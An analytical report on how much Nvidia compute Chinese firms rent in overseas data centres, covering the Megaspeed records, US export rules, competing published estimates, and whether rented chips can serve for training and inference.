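Customs records identify the hardware and its importer, but not the customer who eventually rents it. Indonesian records list 60 servers with H200 chips on 12 June 2024, and 30 servers with H800s entered Malaysia on 21 June. The timing suggests that Apex's money helped pay for the chips, but does not prove it. Bloomberg analysed Malaysian and Indonesian trade records and estimated that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in Southeast Asia.

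Nvidia had a closer view of Megaspeed than most outsiders. It made Megaspeed an official cloud partner soon after the company was founded and later catalogued equipment at its sites. But Nvidia's inventory was about 50,000 chips short of the imports that Bloomberg found.

On 1 December 2026 Reuters reported on Megaspeed's internal records, which cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The records name Apex as a counterparty in some of the largest deals. But they do not show who ultimately used the computing power, whether Chinese companies used it remotely or whether any hardware reached China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals*. The evidence that Alibaba was a major customer comes from Bloomberg and the Financial Times, and the records are consistent with it.

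The dollar figures in the coverage measure different things. For example, Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* cites an October 2025 New York Times finding that Megaspeed had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia's chips.

| Amount | What it covers | Why it is not the amount Alibaba rented |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $474 million | Apex's prepayment in June 2024 | Later agreements were much larger |
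| About $2 billion | Megaspeed's chip purchases, as reported in October 2025 | Purchases do not show who used the chips |
| About $4.2 billion | Apex's advance payments for capacity in Southeast Asia | Some went to other companies, and payment does not show that the chips were running |
| About $4.6 billion | Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware in trade records | Megaspeed rented much of its capacity to Alibaba, but not necessarily all |
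| $13.3 billion | All the deals in the internal records | The sum mixes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions |

The largest figure includes about $300 million in cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) gives the same total in Singapore dollars, so readers could mistake it for a second, larger set of deals.

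Megaspeed recorded a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, as an amendment to an agreement with Apex. The entry doesn't include the type of system, which could be a server with eight chips or a rack with 72, so the order could cover 3,520 chips or 31,680.

The price of about $3.5 million per system suggests that the systems were racks rather than eight-chip servers, since Indosat paid $3.1 million for each of its 72-chip racks. The amount might instead be for computing services, because the amended agreement was for computing power. If it covers three years of service, the price would be about $1.80 per chip-hour for racks, but more than $16 for eight-chip servers, far above the October index price. Racks are therefore the better guess either way. At the B200's rate, 440 of them would equal about 79,000 H100e. This estimates only what Megaspeed ordered, because the records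 do not show how many systems Alibaba ended up using.

### Scrutiny and denials

Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China. US authorities have been investigating the company since 2024, and Singapore's police confirmed an investigation in October 2025. Scrutiny grew in November 2026, after the New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. China has denied this, and Reuters said in a report carried by The Business Times that it could not independently verify the claim. The allegation does not help in estimating how many chips Alibaba rented.

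On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, five of its affiliates and Apex to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is not a finding that diversion had happened. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

The listing also shows how easily a company can be assigned to the wrong country. According to IBTimes UK, the department listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that the company was neither a Malaysian entity nor a data-centre tenant there. Megaspeed's accounts include an Indonesian subsidiary with almost the same name.

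### What providers could record

Providers need most of the relevant information to run their business. To bill a customer, a cloud company has to know which account rented which chips and for how long. If it also knows each customer's ultimate parent, a compiler can calculate the average amount that Chinese companies rented over a period:

average H100e rented = sum of (chip-hours × H100e per chip) ÷ hours in the period

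For example, a company that rents 5,000 B200s for three months has rented 12,500 H100e during those months, or an average of about 3,100 over the year. Unlike an estimate from cloud spending, this calculation does not require guessing the price.

Not every company in the chain has these records. A landlord that houses a customer's own servers can measure their electricity use but may have no record of what each chip does. An owner that leases a whole cluster to a reseller can report the hours it sold but not how the reseller divided them among its customers. The best source is therefore the company that sells directly to the user, which may be small and based in a country that does not require it to report anything.

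### Attempts to collect the information

In January 2024 BIS proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for American companies that rent out servers. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal would have helped to identify users, but not to total the compute they rented. It did not require providers to report every customer's chip-hours, and it applied only to American providers and their resellers, so it would not have covered Indosat renting out its own chips in Jakarta. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025. The identity checks were based mainly on an older order from 2021, but BIS does not appear to have finalized either part by early December 2026.

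BIS tried a different approach in the summer of 2026, when its enforcement arm began a review of how Chinese AI companies reach Nvidia hardware abroad, according to The Next Web. A few days earlier, a White House official had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and also using them remotely through a party in Thailand. The accusation followed Moonshot's July release of Kimi K3, a model whose test results were close to those of the leading American systems.

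The review was to produce one list of countries with black markets that move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The second list was unusual because remote use was legal at the time and BIS's power over it was uncertain, as the Senate had not yet passed RASA. Neither list appears to be public. Even if BIS published them, a list of countries would show where to look for rentals but not how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

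The November rule gives BIS access to much better information, because chip sellers must be able to show it the data centres' customer checks. Sellers must also file monthly reports on chips they send to American-headquartered companies in the five countries that now need licences, including Malaysia and Singapore. But sellers keep the customer records until BIS asks for them, and the monthly reports cover the hardware, so they may contain little information about the tenants.

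Nvidia now requires Southeast Asian providers that want to become official cloud partners to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. The requirement came alongside a reported limit on partners' Chinese business. Nvidia presents the software as a way for operators to monitor the condition and use of their chips. It could also help Nvidia check whether chips are still running at the site that bought them, which would have been useful with Megaspeed. But data from the chips alone cannot identify the tenant, and the reported requirement covers only new partners in one region.

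Malaysia may soon collect some of the missing information. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Import figures would improve estimates of how many chips are installed, and power use would roughly indicate how busy they are, but neither would show who is using them.

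### Privacy and cost

Detailed reporting has drawbacks. A customer's chip-hours can reveal when it is training a new model and how large the model might be, which competitors would like to know. Identity checks also require providers to store personal and financial documents that hackers could steal. Providers would have to check customers outside China too, because they cannot tell which customers are Chinese-owned without checking everyone.

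The cost of checking a customer's ownership is easier to justify for large rentals. A company that leases thousands of chips already has lawyers negotiate the contract, so declaring its ownership adds little work. When someone rents eight chips for an afternoon, the check could cost the provider more than it earns from the rental. A rule that applied only to American providers would also give customers a reason to rent from providers in other countries.

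Providers could reduce the privacy problem by reporting totals for each country instead of naming customers. This would work for a large cloud company with many Chinese tenants, but would do little for a provider like Nscale, where one Chinese company accounted for most of the revenue and anyone could guess which customer the total described. A statistical agency could combine several providers' totals or publish the figures after a delay.

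### The data a count would need

A reliable count would need to record each cluster's chip models, number of chips in operation, site and owner. It would also need each large tenant's ultimate parent company and the chip-hours the tenant reserved and used. Resellers would have to report the capacity they rent from others, so that the count doesn't include it twice. A rough split of use between training, chatbots and recommendations would also let readers leave out work irrelevant to their question.

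No organisation is known to hold all of this. BIS may come closest in early 2027, because operators already above the November rule's threshold have until mid-February to obtain licences for their Chinese customers. Their applications could give BIS the first systematic list of large rentals outside the United States. The list would omit exempt recommendation systems, data centres below the threshold, chips in the United States, and operators that drop their Chinese customers instead of applying. It would be of little use to outside analysts unless BIS published at least the totals.

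## What the published estimates say

Two analysts have published estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Writing for ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria gives a central estimate of about 1 million H100e, while King gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million. Erich Grunewald has estimated the computing power of only one cluster, but that cluster may make up most of the rented compute. All three wrote in the first half of 2026, before the November rule.

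### ChinaTalk's supply count

Zakaria added up four estimates, for the chips that China bought legally, smuggled in, made itself and rented abroad.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
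| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Rented chips are the largest component of the compute China can access, at 36%. With them, China has access to about 14% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Without them, the total falls to 1.8 million H100e, or 9%. China's share is 12% with the low estimate for rentals and 18% with the high one, if the other components stay at their central values.

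The other three components rest on firmer evidence, much of it from Epoch AI. Zakaria's figures for legal purchases and Huawei's chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, which matches Epoch AI's total for Chinese owners because Zakaria used Epoch AI's data. Zakaria then added the smuggled chips and about 204,000 H100e from nine smaller Chinese designers, led by Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head. The count doesn't deduct chips that have burned out.

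ChinaTalk presents 1.8 to 4.8 million as a 90% range, but it appears to have added up the low ends of the four component estimates, then the high ends. That would be correct only if all four estimates were too high or too low together. An error in the estimate of Huawei's output has little to do with an error in the smuggling estimate, so the 90% range should be narrower. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives about 2.2 to 4 million. This range still assumes that Zakaria judged each component's uncertainty correctly, and Zakaria is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

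A commenter on the article cited a Chinese government speech giving the country's AI compute as 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that is 16-bit performance, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China. But the figure is twice the official one for June 2025, so it may be based on a broader definition. It also doesn't measure chips abroad.

### How ChinaTalk simulated the rentals

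Zakaria estimated the rentals with a Monte Carlo simulation, a method that handles uncertain inputs by drawing random values for them many times:

1. Zakaria gave each known project a range of possible sizes. INF Tech's range is narrow because its chip count is known. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor has the greatest effect on the result. Other ranges cover American, European and other Asian data centres.
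2. The program draws a size for each project from its range and adds up the sizes.
3. It adjusts the sum with a multiplier for rentals that nobody has discovered, which it also draws from a range.
4. It repeats the process many times. The median is the middle result, and a 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

For example, if the known projects add up to 800,000 H100e in one draw, a multiplier of 1.25 raises the total to 1 million, and a multiplier of 1.5 raises it to 1.2 million. The multiplier is the weakest input, because known deals are poor evidence of how many are unknown. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. Zakaria thinks access through neoclouds is the least understood part.

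Running the simulation more times doesn't add evidence about the rentals. The result reflects the ranges Zakaria chose, and it can change a lot when a new case comes to light, as happened with ChinaTalk's similar simulation of smuggling in 2025. After news broke of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, Zakaria raised the lower limit for smuggling, and the median rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

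Errors can also affect every project at once. If newspapers tend to report a cluster's planned size instead of its current size, most of the ranges will be too high. A simulation that draws each project's size separately leaves out this shared error, so its range for the total will be too narrow. Epoch AI dealt with a similar problem in its smuggling estimate by adding a random factor that raises or lowers all of 2025's figures together.

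Spending provides a rough check on the result. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100e-hour at the end of 2024. At that price, renting 1,026,000 H100e for a year would cost about $17.5 billion, more than the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. If the chips in Tencent's cancelled Oracle lease were B300s, the same capacity would cost about $5.7 billion at the price implied by that lease.

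The higher bill looks hard to pay out of AI revenue alone. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But ByteDance and Tencent also have large advertising and gaming businesses, and they can negotiate long leases at low prices. The check doesn't rule out 1 million H100e, but it suggests that Chinese tenants would need either low prices or a lot of money from their other businesses.

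### ChinaTalk's demand count

Nick Corvino's estimate for ChinaTalk starts with the work that China's AI systems do and calculates how many chips that work requires:

1. Inference for all Chinese AI services needs 237,000 H100e running continuously. The largest item is 50,000 H100e for businesses that connect their software to AI models, based on a guess that Chinese demand is about 40% of American demand.
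2. At the 55% utilisation that Corvino assumes for inference chips, these services need an installed base of 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino began with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised the figure by half for suspected underreporting, and estimated from there how much training other Chinese organisations do.
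4. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 hours. Dividing 298 million by 2,336 gives about 128,000 H100e.
5. Together, inference and training need about 558,000 H100e. Corvino divides this by 20%, the assumed utilisation of China's whole fleet, to get 2.8 million.

Step 5 multiplies the estimate by five, so the result depends mostly on the 20% figure. Corvino took that figure from conversations and from the range that others commonly propose, and considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the total is 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it is 1.9 million. Corvino says a change of one percentage point moves the result by about 186,000 H100e, which is an average over the whole range. The effect is about 140,000 near 20% and about 500,000 near 10%.

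The workload estimates are uncertain too. Corvino is least confident about the estimate of 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military and industrial systems. But doubling it would raise the final total by only about 15%, much less than the effect of changing fleet utilisation from 20% to 10%.

The calculation also appears to count idle chips twice. Corvino defines fleet utilisation as the share of all the chips China has bought that are working at a given moment. But the 558,000 H100e already include inference chips idle overnight and training chips idle between runs. On average, the chips working at any moment amount to 237,000 H100e for inference plus about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing that sum by 20% gives less than 1.4 million H100e, half the published total. The published total makes sense only if 20% is the share of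 chips installed and in service, whether or not they are busy.

### Why the agreement does not confirm the rentals

Zakaria and Corvino did not compare results until they had finished, and they arrived at almost the same total. Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

The demand count cannot separate rented chips from owned ones. Subtracting Zakaria's 1.8 million H100e of chips inside China from Corvino's total would give about 970,000 H100e of rentals at 20% utilisation, close to Zakaria's rental estimate, but 3.8 million at 10% and only about 40,000 at 30%. Corvino's plausible range is therefore consistent with both very large rentals and almost none. If the idle chips were counted only once, the demand total at 20% would be smaller than Zakaria's count of the chips in China.

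The two counts also differ in scope. Corvino counts chips that China has bought, which would exclude rented ones if taken literally. The recommendation systems Corvino names, such as those of the shopping site Taobao and the video app Douyin, mainly serve people in China. ByteDance probably uses rented chips to serve TikTok users abroad, so Corvino's count may miss part of the demand for rentals.

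### King's two bounds

King's lower bound of 670,000 H100e is the amount of compute that Chinese companies rent, according to press reports and other public sources. It is a true minimum only if those reports are accurate and the chips they describe are running. Tencent's cancelled lease from Oracle shows how a sum of reported deals could be too high.

To find the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies without a cloud business left about 16 million. King then subtracted the compute that leading American AI developers use at cloud companies, which left about 11 million. For this step, King included data centres that opened as late as May 2026, since operators need months to test and install the chips they buy. Sorting out the smaller buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" reduced the total to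 about 9 million.

King subtracted about 5 million H100e for American developers. This looks reasonable, since Epoch AI's later estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind add up to about 4.5 million H100e at the end of 2025.

Customers in other countries already rent some of those 9 million H100e, so Chinese companies can't be using all of them. If they were, China's compute would be nearly 11 million H100e, including the chips inside the country, or more than half the world's total. Nothing in the press reports suggests anything close to that. Averaging the two bounds would give almost 5 million, but no evidence supports that figure either.

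King's upper bound is still useful because it shows that there is enough supply for Chinese companies to rent several times as much compute as newspapers have reported.

### One cluster and the rest

Citing the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Grunewald wrote that ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle, in Southeast Asia, would perhaps reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That is about 625,000 H100e at the B200's conversion rate. In the same forecast, he expected China to acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in all of 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. One rented cluster could provide nearly 80% as much compute as all the chips he expected China to buy, smuggle or make that year.

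The other deals that have published chip counts are much smaller. INF Tech's racks, the planned Aolani cluster, Datasection's two sites and Nscale's capacity in Norway and Indonesia add up to about 154,000 H100e. That total assumes that providers complete every project and that all of Datasection's chips serve Tencent, and it is still less than a quarter of King's lower bound.

Megaspeed could add a significant amount. Nvidia catalogued roughly 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which would equal 86,000 H100e if all were H100s or H200s, and 215,000 H100e if all were B200s. But Chinese companies may not have rented all of them.

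An estimate of around 1 million H100e therefore probably depends more on Oracle and ByteDance than on all the other known tenants and providers combined. If their cluster is half as large as Grunewald expected, the estimate falls by more than 300,000 H100e. Grunewald qualified his figure with "perhaps", and he was describing capacity that Oracle had not finished installing. ChinaTalk and King may have assumed a different size, since they were estimating what Chinese companies could use in the spring.

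### Smuggled chips are a separate total

Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100e, is almost the same as King's lower bound for rented compute, but Epoch AI's figure covers only chips that reached China.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about 208,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch AI assumes smugglers carried more B200s and B300s in 2025. The number of chips differs less, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for ChinaTalk. Using Epoch AI's figure in ChinaTalk's count would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 3 million H100e without changing the rentals.

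ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 also contains a small conversion error. The figure is based on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China that year. Zakaria counted each chip as one H100e. But CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which are much weaker, so Epoch AI converts the same estimate to about 103,000 H100e.

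Epoch AI has to allow for undiscovered cases, as Zakaria does for rentals. Its central assumption is that journalists and authorities have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest similar detection rates, but it says the share could be as low as 10%. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the computing power in its list of alleged diversions, so the estimate also depends on what happened to those chips.

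C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also suggests that known cases are only part of the total. It found diverted chips in just six months of government records and believes its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

The same 25% detection rate would be hard to justify for rentals. Applied to King's lower bound, it would give about 2.7 million H100e. Smugglers have to hide their shipments, whereas the rentals were legal under the rules as BIS then enforced them, and some providers have to tell shareholders about large contracts. But prosecutors had little reason to investigate legal rentals, and journalists could easily miss small ones. The undiscovered share of rentals may therefore be quite different from that of smuggled chips, and no one has measured it.

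### Why the percentages differ

The estimates differ mostly in how much compute they say China has without rentals, so the same amount of rented compute can produce very different percentage increases. King writes that rentals could be increasing China's compute by over 60%, and that ChinaTalk's estimate would mean an increase of at least 80%. ChinaTalk's own figures give 56%.

| Compute before rentals | Increase from 670,000 H100e | Increase from 1,026,000 H100e |
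|---|---|---|
| 1.16 million: official purchases and Huawei's chips | 58% | 88% |
| 1.82 million: ChinaTalk's count of all chips in China | 37% | 56% |
| 2.76 million: official purchases, Huawei's chips and Epoch AI's high smuggling estimate | 24% | 37% |

King's 60% implies a base slightly below 1.16 million H100e, so it appears to leave out smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers. It fairly measures how much rentals add to China's official supply but overstates how much they add to all the compute Chinese companies already had.

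The rentals ChinaTalk estimates raise China's compute by 56%, which makes them 36% of the new total. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips are roughly a third of China's compute, but its total excludes rentals. Adding ChinaTalk's rental estimate to that total would reduce the smuggled share to about 23%.

### Estimates that share sources

Most of these figures rely on Epoch AI's sales data. ChinaTalk used it for the legal purchases, Huawei's output and the world total, and King used it for the upper bound. If Epoch AI has misjudged the average price of an Nvidia chip, the error will affect all of them.

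The smuggling estimates also have a common origin. Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS estimate, and ChinaTalk used it for 2024 and as the starting point for its 2025 simulation. Epoch AI followed the CNAS method for its estimate based on black-market sellers. Its other estimate, based on reported diversions, is more independent. Epoch AI thanks Zakaria and Grunewald for feedback on its report.

For rentals, King describes ChinaTalk's estimate of 1 million H100e as similar to the lower bound. But both analysts worked largely from press reports, so the similarity shows that they read the public evidence in much the same way. Only a few newspapers have investigated these deals in depth, and if they overstated the size of a major cluster, both estimates could be too high.

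Corvino's workload figures depend least on Epoch AI's data, since they come from evidence such as user numbers, company disclosures and DeepSeek's training hours. But they are also the least informative about rentals. A provider's records or a tenant's published power capacity would be a far more useful independent check.

### Capacity added in 2026

The world total of 20 million H100e is for the end of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. Zakaria's 1,026,000 H100e of rentals would be about 2% of that total instead of 5%. To keep a 5% share, Chinese companies would have to rent about 2.6 million H100e.

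Chinese companies have tried to rent more. ByteDance was considering renting more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, or about 17,500 H100e, in addition to the planned Aolani cluster, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Moonshot had discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe. Each cluster would equal about 20,000 H100e. Neither report shows that the chips are in use.

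The additions could be much larger. Tan's article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. But it does not give the share that Chinese customers have reserved, so analysts cannot estimate Chinese rentals from the investment figure.

In November, a major Chinese cloud provider discussed reserving more Nvidia capacity abroad, and smaller AI labs considered doing the same, according to Reuters sources in a report carried by Khaleej Times. The companies feared that Washington would soon restrict these rentals. Contracts signed in a rush could make reserved capacity grow much faster than the number of chips in use.

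Chinese companies also bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. These cards are much weaker than a B300, but they add to the compute that Chinese companies own inside China.

Corvino also applied the same formula to 2-, 5- and 10-fold growth in inference demand during 2026, which gives about 5 million, 11 million and 22 million H100e. These are poor estimates of China's actual supply, because domestic chips are already scarce and some of that growth in demand would probably go unmet.

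The newest published estimates do not show how much the rentals have grown. Epoch AI's October figure of about 10% for China's share of compute since 2022 is close to ChinaTalk's 9% for chips inside the country, but it leaves out chips abroad. ChinaTalk published two figures for the rented share in November, a fifth and two-fifths, one below and one above its April figure of 36%. If the amount inside China were still April's 1.8 million H100e, those shares would mean rentals of about 450,000 and 1.2 million H100e. The amount inside China has grown since then, so rentals should be higher at either share.

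## Whether rented chips can do the work of owned ones

A rented H100 in Malaysia does arithmetic as fast as an owned one in Beijing, but a Chinese developer may not be able to use it for the same work. If rented chips are less useful than owned ones, a total that counts them in full overstates China's compute. How well rented chips substitute for owned ones differs between training a model and serving one.

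### Training abroad

The best evidence that large-scale training on rented chips works is the Financial Times' 2025 report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. According to The Irish Times, the companies' model families, Qwen and Doubao, were by then among the best in the world. The Financial Times did not say how many chips the companies used or which versions they trained abroad. A data-centre operator in Singapore told the paper, "You need the best chips to train the most cutting-edge models," but operators profit when Chinese customers believe this.

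Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre developer GDS, told Asia Times that a company typically sends its data abroad, trains the model there and brings the finished model back. Wojtaszek has an interest in the matter because he also sits on the board of DayOne, which runs data centres in the region.

According to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre to process it. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move 50 terabytes of text in about 11 hours but needs more than nine days for a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of images or video, so flying can be quicker for very large collections. Either way, moving the data delays the start of training but doesn't slow the chips afterwards.

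If each server held eight chips, a common number, the engineers had about 2,400. With chips as fast as DeepSeek's, they could have repeated the 2.8 million chip-hours of training behind its V3 model in about seven weeks. The largest models now need far more compute than V3, which was released in December 2024, but a rental of this size was enough to train a capable model.

DeepSeek trained in China, where it already had a large Nvidia cluster. It was also working closely with Huawei, which had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou. A developer with enough chips at home has little reason to rent, so DeepSeek's choice is weak evidence that rented chips perform worse.

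### Delay between chips and distance to the user

Zakaria estimates in ChinaTalk that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e of compute, but writes that "latency requirements" probably prevent them from using it for large-scale training. Latency is the time data takes to get from one place to another. If Zakaria is right, a comparison of training capacity should leave out most of the rented compute, but the article offers no measurement or calculation to support the claim.

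Latency matters most in training when it is between the chips. They exchange results many times in each step, and a chip often has to wait for the others before it can continue. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so it crosses 100 metres of a data centre in half a millionth of a second. Even with the delay added by network equipment, the total can still be a few millionths. A signal takes at least 22 thousandths of a second to travel the roughly 4,500 kilometres from Beijing to Johor one way.

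Suppose one training step needs 1,000 exchanges between chips, one after another. If each exchange takes 5 microseconds, they take 0.005 seconds in total. If half the chips were in Beijing and half in Johor, and every exchange had to travel between the two cities, the step would spend at least 22 seconds waiting, which is too slow for training to be practical.

A developer who rents a whole cluster in Johor doesn't have this problem, because all the chips are in Johor. The engineers in Beijing upload the data, start the job and receive progress reports, and a delay of a fraction of a second in those reports doesn't affect the training. A reader made a similar objection in a comment on the ChinaTalk article, and thought Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were a bigger barrier. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the physics supports it on latency, and so does the Financial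 Times' reporting on Alibaba and ByteDance.

### Capacity spread over many sites

Zakaria's claim is more convincing about the rented compute as a whole. Chips in different countries could not easily work together on one training run, even if a single tenant rented them all. At two bytes per parameter, each round of updates for a trillion-parameter model is about 2 terabytes, which takes 40 seconds to send between two sites at 400 gigabits per second. Developers can reduce this traffic by letting each site work alone for many steps before combining the results, but this makes training more complicated and can make the model worse.

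The chips inside China are scattered too, since they belong to many companies, come from several designers and include smuggled batches. Scattering therefore justifies discounting rented chips only if they are more scattered than owned ones, and they may be less so. Three sites in Johor hold most of the known overseas compute linked to Chinese tenants, and ByteDance's cluster with Oracle could account for more than half of Zakaria's rental estimate.

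The November 2026 rule could spread new rentals across smaller clusters. According to the National Law Review, BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share computing resources or workloads, to stop operators from dividing a large cluster on paper to stay under the threshold of about 750 H100s. A tenant might rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites, but combining them for one training run would bring them over the threshold. On the 700 chips at one site, DeepSeek's V3 run would take about five and a half months.

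The same ten sites could serve a chatbot quite well, because each can process its own users' requests without waiting for the others. Spreading chips across sites therefore hinders inference much less than training.

### Serving users from abroad

For inference, distance from the user usually matters little. A round trip between Beijing and Johor takes at least 45 milliseconds. Because the answer is streamed, the user waits for that trip about once, which adds about half a percent to an answer that takes ten seconds to write. Real connections are slower, since cables do not run in straight lines and traffic can be heavy. The delay is more noticeable in spoken conversation, or when an AI agent has to exchange hundreds of messages with a computer in China to finish a task.

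Chinese data rules are a more serious obstacle. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that private data cannot be moved out of the country. Such a ban could affect inference as well as training, since people put personal details and company records into their questions. The insiders probably simplified the rules, because China's Personal Information Protection Law allows some transfers abroad under conditions such as a government security assessment. Wojtaszek said companies can export their data for training, which is compatible with the insiders' account if he meant material such as public web text.

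Neither problem arises when the customers are outside China. Alibaba and ByteDance use data centres in Southeast Asia to serve customers abroad, and Chinese companies are also expanding their access to data centres in places such as the Middle East. A rented chip in Indonesia is more convenient for serving a user in Jakarta than an identical chip the company owns in Beijing.

Chinese companies also have better alternatives to foreign chips for inference than for training. According to The Irish Times, they increasingly use domestic chips to answer requests. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend chips and Alibaba Cloud supported Moonshot's Kimi K3 from the day of its release. This shows that the model runs on Ascend chips, but not how fast it runs or how many users the chips can serve. A company can still train on rented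 Nvidia chips abroad and serve its Chinese users on Huawei chips at home, which makes the rented chips more valuable to it than their location would suggest.

### Moonshot

Moonshot's chips have probably attracted more reporting than those of any other Chinese start-up, and the reports are easy to confuse. The company released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions at about the same time so that it could serve existing users, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe*. It was also reportedly seeking more Blackwell chips for a much larger successor, Kimi K4 (Chen, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, 2026).

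Moonshot's main cluster reportedly comes from Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Moonshot trains and runs its Kimi models on about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. They identified the chips as H200s. Alibaba called the H200 claim "completely groundless", but it did not deny supplying 20,000 Nvidia chips or name another model. Moonshot and Nvidia declined to comment. If the chips are H200s, the cluster equals 20,000 H100 equivalents. If they are H20s, from the same generation, it equals only 3,000.

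Bloomberg's sources apparently did not reveal where this cluster is, so it may be in China and is not evidence of training abroad. It does suggest that a developer can build a leading model without owning the hardware. Renting from Alibaba did not put Moonshot at an obvious disadvantage to it. Some of Alibaba's staff were reportedly disappointed that Moonshot's Kimi beat their own Qwen on several tests, although both teams had comparable resources for training.

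On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also accessed such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (The Straits Times, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). Press accounts of his post give no number of servers and no supporting evidence, and "likely" suggests that he was inferring the servers' purpose. Moonshot had not responded publicly by the next day (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Someone familiar with Moonshot's procurement told Bloomberg that the company could get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but it was unclear whether it rented them legally or bought them without permission.

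Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. If this is true, part of K3's quality comes from Anthropic's work, so K3 is a poor test of what Moonshot's chips can do. Hamit notes that some experts doubt Fable was the main source, because K3 came out so soon after Fable did.

Two of the four unnamed people who spoke to CNBC said Moonshot wanted to rent chips in Europe mainly for inference, to serve its users, and another knew of interest in training clusters, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). None of the four reported a completed deal, and Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to CNBC's questions. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes talks with at least one data centre. An interest in inference fits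 the pause in subscriptions and suggests that Moonshot did not consider distance a serious problem for at least some of its customers.

### Price and contract terms

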